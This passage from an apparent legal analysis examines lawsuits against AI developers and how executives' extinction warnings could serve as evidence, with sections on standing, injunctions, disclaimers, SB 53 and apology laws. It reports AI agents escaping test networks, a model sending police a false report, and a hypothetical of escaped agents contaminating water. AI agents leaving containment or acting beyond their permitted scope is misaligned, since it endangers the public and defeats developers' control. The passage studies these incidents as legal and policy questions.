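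Shortly before Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had additional safeguards in place. Its better response may be to argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Courts are usually wary of that argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again. Uthmeier could also argue that the pause shows a halt is practical.

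No hearing or ruling on the motion had come to light by early December 2026.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that they want the court to freeze frontier AI development.

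The complaint begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and several later incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then accuse the developers of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, and they agree with that assessment: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

With that sentence, the nonprofits use the quotations differently from Florida, which cites the blog post mainly to show that Altman knew about a danger and misled people. The nonprofits want the judge to believe that the danger is real, so they are offering the executives' statements for their truth and must satisfy the party admission rule separately for each company.

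The quotations are much stronger evidence against some defendants than others. The statements the plaintiffs quote from company leaders and Google DeepMind's paper include only one numerical estimate, Amodei's 25 percent, although the plaintiffs write that the developers "assign" high odds to disaster. Against Meta, they quote Zuckerberg's reference to "many important concerns", which is weak support for the claim that Meta assigns such odds.

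Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, about a year before he co-founded OpenAI and years before he founded xAI, the forerunner of SpaceX's AI business. He spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Musk himself is not a defendant, so to use the 2014 remark as evidence that what he said was true, the nonprofits would have to explain how he could have been speaking for a business that did not yet exist.

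The nonprofits also quote a 2016 *New Yorker* profile in which Altman said he preps for survival. The profile is more useful than his 2015 remarks because OpenAI existed by then. But the nonprofits join his comment about preparing for disaster to a separate fragment about AI attacking people. OpenAI will want the judge to see what he said between the two, and whether AI was the only disaster he had in mind.

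The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can prove a practice unlawful by showing that it violates another law, and the nonprofits rely on public nuisance law. They argue that frontier AI development unreasonably endangers the public, that creating such a danger is an unlawful nuisance, and that a company that does so for profit engages in an unlawful business practice.

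This indirect route avoids a requirement that would be very hard to meet for extinction. A private plaintiff who sues directly over a public nuisance usually has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, and extinction would harm everyone in the same way. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must instead show that they lost money or property because of the practice. They can win an injunction but not damages, which suits plaintiffs who want a freeze.

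California gives defendants 30 days after service to respond to a complaint, so the developers' answers were not due before mid-December. For now, the nonprofits' interpretation of the quotations is only an allegation.

### The eight states' suits

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports their allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and, as in Florida, wants industry-wide policies.

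The states can prove those allegations without mentioning extinction. The important statements for their case are OpenAI's promises about safety, and the best evidence against those promises would be internal reports of what ChatGPT told vulnerable users. An executive's warning about superintelligence might help show that the company took safety seriously in public, but it would not show that anyone knew the chatbot was giving bad advice to teenagers.

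### What changes when the aim is to prevent harm

These plaintiffs have good reasons not to rely on strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Section 20 makes a defendant pay for physical harm that has already happened, and the catastrophe the executives describe has not. Consumer law lets a state act on misleading advertising even if nobody is injured. Nuisance law lets a judge order a company to end a danger to the public.

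The change of aim also alters what the executives' statements can prove.

| | Strict liability for a past injury | Order to prevent future harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the plaintiff must show | Physical injury or property damage | A threat likely or serious enough to justify an order |
| Warnings about future AI | Often weak, because a different system caused the injury | Directly relevant, because the order concerns future systems |
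| Proof that safeguards would work | Hurts the plaintiff, because less risk remains | Helps the plaintiff, because the judge can require the safeguards |
| Result if the plaintiff wins | Money | A change in the defendant's conduct |

Florida therefore does not face the residents' dilemma over safeguards. Uthmeier is asking the court to require safeguards, so he wants to prove that they work. The word "mitigating" in the extinction statement weakens a strict liability claim but supports his request.

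The nonprofits' case differs because they want a freeze. If good safeguards would make frontier development acceptably safe, a judge could order them and let the work continue. Hubinger's comment that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence helps the nonprofits more, since it suggests that only stopping would be enough.

Strict liability could still matter in either suit. The Second Restatement treats an abnormally dangerous activity as conduct that can create a public nuisance, even if the defendant did not intend to interfere with anyone. A plaintiff who cannot show that developers are careless could therefore argue that the danger remaining after reasonable care is itself the nuisance.

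### Who may sue

In *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, Law360 asked lawyers whether anyone could sue before disaster strikes if the risk executives warn about is real, and the lawyers were doubtful.

One difficulty is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have enough at stake to bring the case. In federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that has happened or is imminent, and someone who fears extinction, a risk everyone shares, will have trouble showing one. Plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to prefer state courts, which set their own standing rules. An attorney general who enforces state law generally doesn't have to show a personal injury, so standing is a much smaller problem for Florida.

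*California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) helps the nonprofits argue that they have standing. A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it considered unlawful. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can have standing under the Unfair Competition Law if it diverts resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, not counting money spent preparing the lawsuit.

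Each nonprofit would therefore need records of harm, such as staff hours spent helping families or schools deal with harmful AI. Those records might establish its right to sue, but they would provide little evidence about extinction risk. A developer could then argue that the nonprofit lost only some staff time and is asking for a remedy far larger than that injury.

### Harm that has not happened

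Courts can stop a nuisance before it injures anyone, but they usually require convincing evidence that it will. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company ran a hazardous waste site above an abandoned coal mine. Witnesses testified that the ground could sink and let chemicals escape. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste, although the feared escape had not occurred.

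Justice Ryan, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. Section 20 combines likelihood and severity in a similar way. A plaintiff who quotes an extinction estimate will want a judge to adopt Justice Ryan's approach.

A developer would point out that experts in the Illinois case could examine the mine, the soil and the chemicals, but nobody can inspect a future superintelligence. Christiano's estimate of 4 percent over the next year at least gives a judge a date in the near future, but he did not base it on a model.

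An order against one company might also prevent only part of the danger. If Christiano is right about the 4 percent and OpenAI accounts for a hypothetical one-fifth of it, stopping OpenAI for a year would reduce the risk by at most 4% × 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points. The reduction would be smaller if competitors hired OpenAI's researchers and moved faster. The nonprofits partly avoid this objection by suing five developers, but their suit leaves out developers abroad.

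A temporary injunction is harder to get than an order after trial because the judge has to act before hearing all the evidence. Piedmont Exedra describes the usual requirements in federal court: the plaintiff is likely to win, the plaintiff would suffer irreparable injury while the case continues, the balance of fairness favors the plaintiff, and the injunction would benefit the public. State courts use similar tests, and some make them easier to meet for a government enforcing its own laws. Extinction would be irreparable, but Florida still has to prove that extinction or some lesser disaster is a real threat while the case is pending.

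The federal judge who denied Musk an early injunction against OpenAI in 2025 noted that Musk's evidence included hearsay and media reports, and that sworn declarations contradicted some of them. Uthmeier also relies partly on press reports. A sworn statement from someone who has studied OpenAI's incident logs would help him more than another quotation from Altman.

### Asking a judge to supervise an industry

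Even a judge who takes the danger seriously may doubt that a court should manage AI research. In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over the marketing of opioid painkillers. The court refused to extend public nuisance to the manufacture and sale of lawful products, partly because that would have judges decide policy questions better left to the other branches. OpenAI will surely make the same argument about ChatGPT, though Florida's courts don't have to follow Oklahoma's.

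The wording of Uthmeier's main request makes the problem worse. An injunction has to tell the defendant in reasonable detail what it may not do, so a judge in Highlands County would have to decide what counts as a new model, which guardrails are good enough, and who is independent enough to approve them. Most of the affected work takes place in California, where OpenAI is based, and OpenAI would object that one Florida court should not set the terms for a worldwide business.

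Courts have overcome some of these difficulties before when supervising prisons and school systems for years, often with an expert monitor's help. Uthmeier could ask for a narrower order, such as one requiring an outside review before OpenAI tests hacking agents on machines with a route to the internet. That order would be easier to enforce, and he could support it with the July incident instead of a prediction of human extinction.

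The judge can also grant some requests and refuse others. An order to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe would resemble those in ordinary consumer protection cases and would require little supervision. An order to halt model development would need much stronger evidence, and the executives' statements alone are unlikely to be enough.

### When talk of slowing down becomes the accusation

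Uthmeier wants Altman to act on what he said about slowing down. In a separate competition suit, the plaintiffs cite similar statements by developers as evidence that the companies unlawfully agreed, secretly or openly, not to compete.

Good intentions would not necessarily excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court held that they could not justify restraining competition on the ground that competition itself was dangerous. A court might reject a similar defense from an AI developer that agreed with its rivals to delay new models.

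However, public statements are weak proof of an agreement. Several executives can say that the industry should slow down because each believes it or hopes the others will go first. The employees' letter is especially weak proof because its signatories asked the government to act, and under the *Pennington* decision, joint efforts to influence public officials are protected from antitrust liability.

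The plaintiffs have so far only alleged a conspiracy. If they proved it, they could use a statement that one developer made to further the conspiracy as evidence against the others, which the nonprofits cannot do with Amodei's estimate. Developers that want to slow down together without that legal risk have a reason to seek a law requiring it, because obeying a statute is not a private agreement with competitors.

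## How developers can disclaim or soften their statements

A developer facing a lawsuit can explain its leaders' past statements about extinction to the judge and jury. It can also change what its people say in future, but both responses can backfire.

### "That was his personal view"

In the water utility case, the chief executive may testify that he signed the extinction statement in a personal capacity. A disclaimer he wrote at the time would support him, as would proof that the company's press office wasn't involved in the signing. The residents would look for evidence that a publicist arranged the signature or that a lobbyist cited it to lawmakers.

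Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post saying AI could kill all humans as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) described the post as officially sanctioned. Anthropic can say that Hubinger spoke for himself if the post was a blunder, but not if someone at the company approved it. A plaintiff could find out in discovery by asking who saw the post before it went up.

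The reply that an employee was speaking only for himself can keep his statement out of a California court, but it does little to show that the company was unaware of the danger. If Anthropic said this to a jury about the head of its alignment science team, the jurors would wonder what the company believed and whether it had asked him. The reply is even weaker for a chief executive, because if he personally believes that agents may attack water systems, he also knows of that danger when he is running the company.

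### "That was about future AI, or the whole industry"

A developer can argue that the statement was about future systems, and support this with the statement's full text and test results showing that the model in the lawsuit lacked the ability the speaker feared. But the developer must then say at what point a model counts as one of those future systems.

In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. If an ordinary chatbot had injured someone that month, OpenAI could fairly have answered that the warning did not apply. But by September 2026, Altman was describing models as becoming superhuman in many capabilities. A plaintiff injured after that would ask which model the warning covers and how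 OpenAI would know. OpenAI would also have trouble telling jurors that an agent was primitive if it advertised the agent as the most capable ever built.

A developer gives up less by saying that its warning was about the whole industry, because a plaintiff already has to narrow a field-wide estimate to one company's share of the danger. But a warning about the industry normally includes the speaker's own company, so a developer that wants to exclude itself must show that it is safer than its competitors. That evidence helps against both claims if the developer followed its safer practices on the day of the accident, but otherwise it shows that the developer could have taken better care.

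### "That was marketing"

Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world was partly a joke, and OpenAI can say so. A signed statement or a long essay is harder to dismiss as rhetoric. For those, a developer's lawyers might borrow the argument of some of the industry's harshest critics that talk of extinction is a sales strategy.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to appear to sell very powerful technology. Customers who hear that AI could wipe out civilization may conclude that it can surely handle a routine task like email. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes a similar claim about investors, who he thinks are impressed by predictions of disaster. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that relies on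 hype and adds to it. Seymour also says that the danger gives researchers a reason to keep building, because they believe that less scrupulous people will otherwise build the technology first.

Kayser-Bril describes a political motive for the warnings. He notes that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and according to Kayser-Bril none of them observed it. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. In Kayser-Bril's view, the warnings drew attention away from present harms and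 let executives present themselves as the only people able to control their creations.

This history shows that the warnings were useful to the companies, but not that the companies invented them for that purpose. AI models improved a great deal between 2021 and 2023, so officials might have changed their priorities even without the warnings. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed how powerful the story was than planned it together.

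Many of the speakers were worried before they had anything to sell, which is the best reply to the critics. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a discussion from October 27, 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy for reducing AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the field. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Altman's history is less clear-cut because he was already investing in startups when he wrote his blog post, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

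People with no AI company to promote are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or higher. He also notes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic. Some of the largest sellers of AI, meanwhile, have played down the danger. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, though one would expect him to emphasize the danger if fear were such good advertising.

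Alexander goes too far when he calls all the marketing theories clearly false, because someone can hold a belief for years and later discover that it attracts investors. Serazio allows for this, writing that the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to. Seymour, too, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

A developer's argument that its extinction warning was marketing loses most of its value in court if the warning was also sincere. A sincere warning shows that the speaker recognised the danger, even if it also attracted investors. To defeat that inference, the developer would need evidence that the speaker did not believe the warning, such as a message telling colleagues that talk of extinction would help close a funding round, and few companies would want a jury to see such a message.

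A developer that called its warnings hype would also be accusing its own leaders of misleading people. Anthropic included its warning about existential risk in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion in such a document is false if the company doesn't sincerely hold it. If Anthropic told a jury that its warnings were hype, investors who had paid a high price because they took the warnings as proof of the technology's power could quote that defense in their own lawsuit. They would still have to show that the exaggeration mattered.

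The 2013 discussion that Alexander offers as evidence helps Amodei's reputation, but a plaintiff could also use it to argue that he had understood the danger for more than a decade.

A developer that doubts the danger would do better to say that its executive was sincere but mistaken. In one version of that argument, Seymour writes that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does, and that theories of AI takeover mistake a regular pattern in its output for a real motive. An expert could explain this to a jury without accusing anyone of lying. But it would not help much in the water utility case, because an agent can raise the dose of a chemical without any inner motive.

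### "That was a responsible warning"

A developer can argue that its executive told the public about the danger, and jurors may respect that. The argument works best if the company has dated evidence of what it did next, such as tests it paid for or a release it delayed.

Amodei could point to his time at OpenAI. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account that says Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as the company's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI developers to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This account helps Amodei and hurts OpenAI, and Hedley could testify to it.

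A warning can also identify a precaution that the company did not take. In September 2026 Amodei said that if developers used an extra year or two from a slowdown to advance alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Someone injured by an Anthropic model could ask why the company hadn't slowed down. Anthropic would answer that he was describing a slowdown by the industry, and that stopping alone would let less careful competitors take the lead.

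Critics find that answer self-serving. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement, signed the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that contrasts the company's warnings about self-improving AI with its race to be the first to build it. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic told her that it wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. A judge would probably exclude Adler's report of other people's opinions. But lawyers can fairly cross-examine a company about the contrast between its warnings and its conduct, and a developer opens more of its conduct to questions the more it praises its own candor.

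A developer must also choose its replies carefully, because some of them conflict. It can argue that a remark was a personal view and that it concerned future systems, since both may be true, but it can't persuasively tell the same jury that a warning was both a sales pitch and an act of conscience.

### What leaders have already softened

In a resignation post quoted by Axios, Coxon alleged that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear privately. He named nobody, so the post is weak evidence about any one person. His testimony could be much more useful. In a federal suit against Anthropic, he could repeat what an Anthropic executive had told him about the company's work, because he heard the words himself and they would count as a party admission by the company.

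A comparison of dated statements is more reliable than a general accusation. The table sets earlier wording beside later wording.

| Speaker or document | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Altman on the outcome | January 2023: "lights-out for all of us" if AI goes badly | 2025: "impressive but manageable" |
| Altman on regulation | 2023: urged senators to license developers | 2025: called a government approval requirement "disastrous" for US leadership |
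| Amodei on the odds | September 2025: 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | September 2026: chance of things going wrong "not all that high" |
| OpenAI's safety framework | December 2023: tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability | April 2025: no longer tracked it |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Before February 2026: included a commitment to pause | Since then: separates its own plans from recommendations for the industry |

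Altman's wording became milder, and the Future of Life Institute concludes that he "appears to have tempered his warnings". But his two remarks on the outcome are not directly comparable, because in 2023 he was describing what happens if AI goes badly, and in 2025 what living through the change would feel like. OpenAI also published its statement about catastrophic risk several months after his calmer essay. His change of mind on regulation is clearer, but a person can believe that a danger is grave and still think licensing is a bad way to deal with it.

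The evidence that Amodei changed his position comes from a critic's account. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) writes that the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost at once. In this account, Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. A lawyer should get the full recording before treating this as a retreat from 25 percent, because someone might honestly call 25 percent "not all that high", or might think extinction much less likely than other bad outcomes.

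Amodei had also become more alarmed in other public remarks. His January 2026 essay was a sequel to an optimistic one from 2024, and Axios reported that he wrote it to jar readers. In the same month as the Cooper interview, he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks and that "we need to slow down". A plaintiff could ask whether he meant to include Anthropic in "the industry".

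Some apparent changes in risk estimates are only differences in what the speaker was estimating. Alexander quotes Christiano's earlier estimate of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Christiano's September 2026 figures are lower, at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, but they cover short fixed periods, whereas the earlier estimate assumed that human-level AI had arrived.

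The frameworks are easier to compare because the companies published successive versions. OpenAI explained that it would address persuasion through its rules for users and for model behavior, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic said it could not keep the stricter commitments if competitors ignored them. These changes may have made the companies less safe, but the companies disclosed them.

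None of the comparisons proves a motive. Altman may have softened his tone to reassure investors, or because ChatGPT had behaved better than he feared. The investor explanation would have to account for why he sounded alarmed again in September 2026, the month before Serazio wrote that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was considering selling shares to the public. A plaintiff who alleges a motive needs drafts, messages between colleagues or testimony. She may not get all of them, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, though not the underlying facts. She can ask an executive under oath what he believed about the danger, but not what his lawyer told him to say about it.

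### What lawyers can change

The simplest precaution is a disclaimer on personal posts, like the one Marks used. It is honest if the post really is personal, but it helps the company much more in California state court than in federal court.

Some companies may also require lawyers to approve posts about risk. Legal review can remove mistakes, such as giving an estimate without naming the outcome. But a post that the legal department has edited and approved looks much less like a personal view, and the company may have authorised a statement it wanted to disclaim.

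Vaguer wording can mislead even if every word is true. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), shareholders alleged that Google had discovered a software flaw exposing users' private data and that an internal memo had warned of trouble with regulators if the flaw became public. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed the main part of the shareholders' suit to proceed, because a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has begun to happen. An AI developer whose agents have already escaped a test network might mislead investors in the same way by writing only that agents "could" behave unexpectedly.

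Developers can often lawfully say nothing about a risk. The US Supreme Court explained in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it makes a pure omission, while one who tells his parents only that he had dessert tells a half-truth. A chief executive may therefore decline to give a catastrophe estimate in an interview. But if he says that the company tests its agents on a closed network, he has to mention any times they left it.

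### Where the law requires an accurate account

A company that offers shares to the public has less freedom to keep quiet, because investors can sue over an important omission from its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Federal law gives listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as predictions and plans. It can protect a prediction that turns out wrong if the company labeled it as a prediction and added specific cautions. But the safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the prospectus it used in November 2026. It also applies only to investors' claims under securities law, so it would not protect Anthropic from a claim by someone whom an AI agent had injured.

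California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, including statements made outside securities filings. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable estimate therefore doesn't violate the law if it proves wrong, but a reassurance that contradicts the developer's own test results probably does. Exaggerating the risk could also be a violation, which gives a company another reason not to claim that its warnings were a sales pitch.

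Large developers must also publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety frameworks. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules make it risky to quietly remove mention of a dangerous ability from a framework.

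The law also limits a developer's power to silence its safety staff. Under SB 53, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Federal rules separately forbid companies from impeding reports of securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

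Those protections cover reports to officials and managers. They don't give an employee a general right to post about extinction on X, and a company can still protect real trade secrets. Departing employees have sometimes had to risk losing money to stay free to speak. According to Alexander, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

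### Why the earlier warning survives

Suppose the executive in the water utility case gave a calmer speech six months after his Senate testimony and said that water systems were safe from AI agents. The residents could still use the testimony, because the rule on party admissions has no time limit and he would still have known about the danger he had described to the senators.

The later speech would matter if he had a good reason for it, such as new tests showing that the company's agents could not operate industrial controls. He might then reasonably have changed his mind before the accident. But the company would have to produce the tests. Without them, jurors may conclude that he had changed only his wording.

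Deleting a statement would be worse for a developer than disclaiming or softening it. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it deletes a post to keep it from the other side and no copy can replace it, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume the post was unfavorable to the company.

An unexplained change can also affect the amount of damages. California allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, and fraud includes deliberately concealing an important fact to injure someone or deprive them of their rights. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. A chief executive's early warning helps prove that he was conscious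 of the danger, and a later reassurance may help prove that he disregarded it.

*Toole v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967) is an example of the stronger evidence. A drug company had promoted a cholesterol medicine as virtually nontoxic although its own animal tests had shown eye damage. A patient who took it developed cataracts, and a California appeals court upheld punitive damages. A change of tone between two speeches would not have been enough to support his case, which rested on test results and on what the company had told doctors and regulators about them.

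Florida is trying to make a similar case against OpenAI. When Florida Attorney General Uthmeier announced the suit, he accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". His complaint also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for reckless and willful conduct. To prove suppression, Florida will need the internal warnings and evidence of who decided to withhold them. Altman's calmer 2025 essay may make jurors suspicious, but it can't show that anyone at OpenAI withheld a report about ChatGPT.

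### One warning, rewritten twice

Return to the developer that runs 5,000 hacking tests a year. Suppose that well before the accident it knows that its agents escaped 15 times in the past year, that no escaped agent reached a control system, and that an outside expert expects about 1 escape in 50 to cause physical harm even if utilities are careful. The chief executive drafts a blunt sentence for the company's blog:

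"Our agents are going to poison a city's water, and nobody knows how to stop them."

A nervous adviser replaces it with this:

"We test our agents in secure, sealed environments and have seen no evidence that they endanger public infrastructure."

The blunt version overstates what the company knows, because it presents a possibility as a certainty and omits the safeguards that utilities have. The rewrite is worse, because readers will assume that agents stay inside a sealed environment, but the company knows of 15 that didn't. The expert's estimate is also evidence of danger, however precise it is. If the residents found both drafts and the escape logs, they could argue that the company had deliberately hidden what it knew.

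An accurate version takes more words:

"In 5,000 hacking tests over the past year, our agents left their sealed network 15 times. None reached an industrial control system. An outside expert estimates that about 1 escape in 50 could cause physical harm, such as contaminated water, even if utilities take reasonable care. That estimate is uncertain because no such injury has happened yet. It covers only our current agents during testing, not our customers' use of them or AI in general."

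This version would help the residents more than the blunt one because it gives a rate of escapes and an estimate of the danger left after reasonable care. But the company could defend each sentence with a log or a witness, and the residents would struggle to persuade a jury that the company had concealed the danger.

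## Whether use in court discourages candid warnings

If a company publishes an honest account of its agents escaping, that account can help anyone the agents later injure sue the company. Victims of a competitor with the same record would have less to quote if that competitor had published nothing. If being frank makes developers easier to sue, their lawyers have a reason to recommend silence, and the public learns less about the danger.

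People who defend using such statements as evidence reply that anyone injured by a known danger should be able to prove that the company knew about it. Liability also gives a company a reason to act on a warning, since it can avoid a lawsuit by preventing the accident.

### Speaking up and acting

Both sides can be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance of an accident for which it would owe $30 million if it lost in court. The victims would win 60 percent of the time if the chief executive had publicly warned of the danger, and 50 percent if he had said nothing. A safeguard would halve the chance of the accident. The table gives the company's expected damages, excluding the cost of the safeguard.

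| | Executive warns the public | Executive stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Safeguard | $0.9 million | $0.75 million |

Installing the safeguard saves the company far more than staying silent does, which supports the defenders of liability. But the company pays least if it does both. Its own agents would then be safer, while its competitors would not hear about the problem and water utilities would not know to hurry their security updates.

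The legal benefit of staying silent depends on how much a public warning would raise a developer's chance of losing a lawsuit, which nobody has measured for AI. The increase is probably small for a general warning about extinction, which proves little about a particular accident. A silent developer can also lose, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have recognised and plaintiffs can demand its test records. A specific report that AI systems had escaped containment would raise the chance more, since victims might not otherwise know which records to ask for.

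### What AI developers have done so far

No study appears to have tested whether lawsuits make AI developers less candid, and the public record offers only clues. Florida quoted Altman's 2015 blog post against him in a lawsuit on June 1, 2026. Three months later, OpenAI published Pachocki's frank essay about its own agents, Altman sounded more alarmed than he had in 2025, and Hubinger posted his extinction estimate. Altman's milder wording in 2025 came before the Florida suit, so the suit cannot explain it.

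These companies evidently kept issuing warnings after being quoted in a complaint. But outsiders can't know how many warnings the companies' lawyers stopped. No developer is known to have lost a case because of what its leaders said about extinction, and a large verdict could change the companies' behavior. For now, most of the evidence comes from medicine and aviation, where people have had to decide for much longer whether to speak candidly when their words could be used in court.

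### Laws that protect doctors' apologies

A patient who sues for malpractice may be able to use the doctor's apology for a mistake as evidence. Thirty-nine states have passed apology laws, which keep some of these statements out of malpractice trials. Fields, Mello and Kachalia (2020), in *Apology laws and malpractice liability*, explain that most of the laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", and that a minority also protect explanations or admissions of fault. Legislators mainly hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue, though the laws may also encourage candor.

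Doctors say less than they think they should. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021) describes a survey of 338 doctors, 95 percent of whom felt obliged to tell patients about a harmful error. Only 41 percent had disclosed a minor error and 5 percent a major one, though some may never have made a major error. Fear of a lawsuit was one reason for not disclosing errors. Others included inexperience with such conversations and worry about colleagues' reactions.

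The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu tested the effects of apology laws with a national database of malpractice payments. McMichael (2019), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, summarises their results. The number of resolved claims that led to a payment rose by 14 to 15 percent at first, which Ho and Liu attributed to faster settlements. In four states that adopted the laws early, the laws had no long-run effect on the number of claims, or possibly reduced it. Average payments were $32,342 lower in states with apology laws. However, the database omits claims that ended without a payment, which are more than half of all claims.

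McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) avoided that gap by using a large insurer's records of both paid and unpaid claims. They studied 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty over eight years, about 9,000 people according to a Vanderbilt University summary on Newswise. The laws did not change the number of claims. But among doctors who did not perform surgery, claims became 46 percent more likely to turn into lawsuits, and payments more than doubled. The laws had no substantial effect on claims against surgeons.

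The researchers' explanation is that surgical patients can often see that something went wrong, whereas other patients may learn of a mistake only from the apology. Even if a judge excludes the apology from evidence, the patient who heard it still knows whom to sue and why. The study covered one specialty, which the researchers did not name, and only laws that protect expressions of sympathy. Laws that also protect admissions of fault might work differently.

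Other studies give little reason to expect that protected apologies will prevent lawsuits. McMichael examined 1.6 million hospital stays by heart attack patients and found no sign that apology laws reduced defensive medicine, meaning treatment that doctors provide mainly to avoid being sued. *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits* (Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,115 participants read about medical mishaps with or without an apology. The apologies had no statistically significant effect on whether participants said they would sue, and physical and emotional damage mattered much more. The cases came from real social media posts, but the researchers added each apology as a single written sentence, which is a poor substitute for a doctor speaking to an injured patient.

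The most encouraging results come from a program at the University of Michigan's health system that did much more than protect statements from use in court. The health system looked for errors, told patients about them and offered compensation. Between 2001 and 2007, new claims fell by about 36 percent, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patients, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from $405,921 to $228,308. These figures track one health system over time, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

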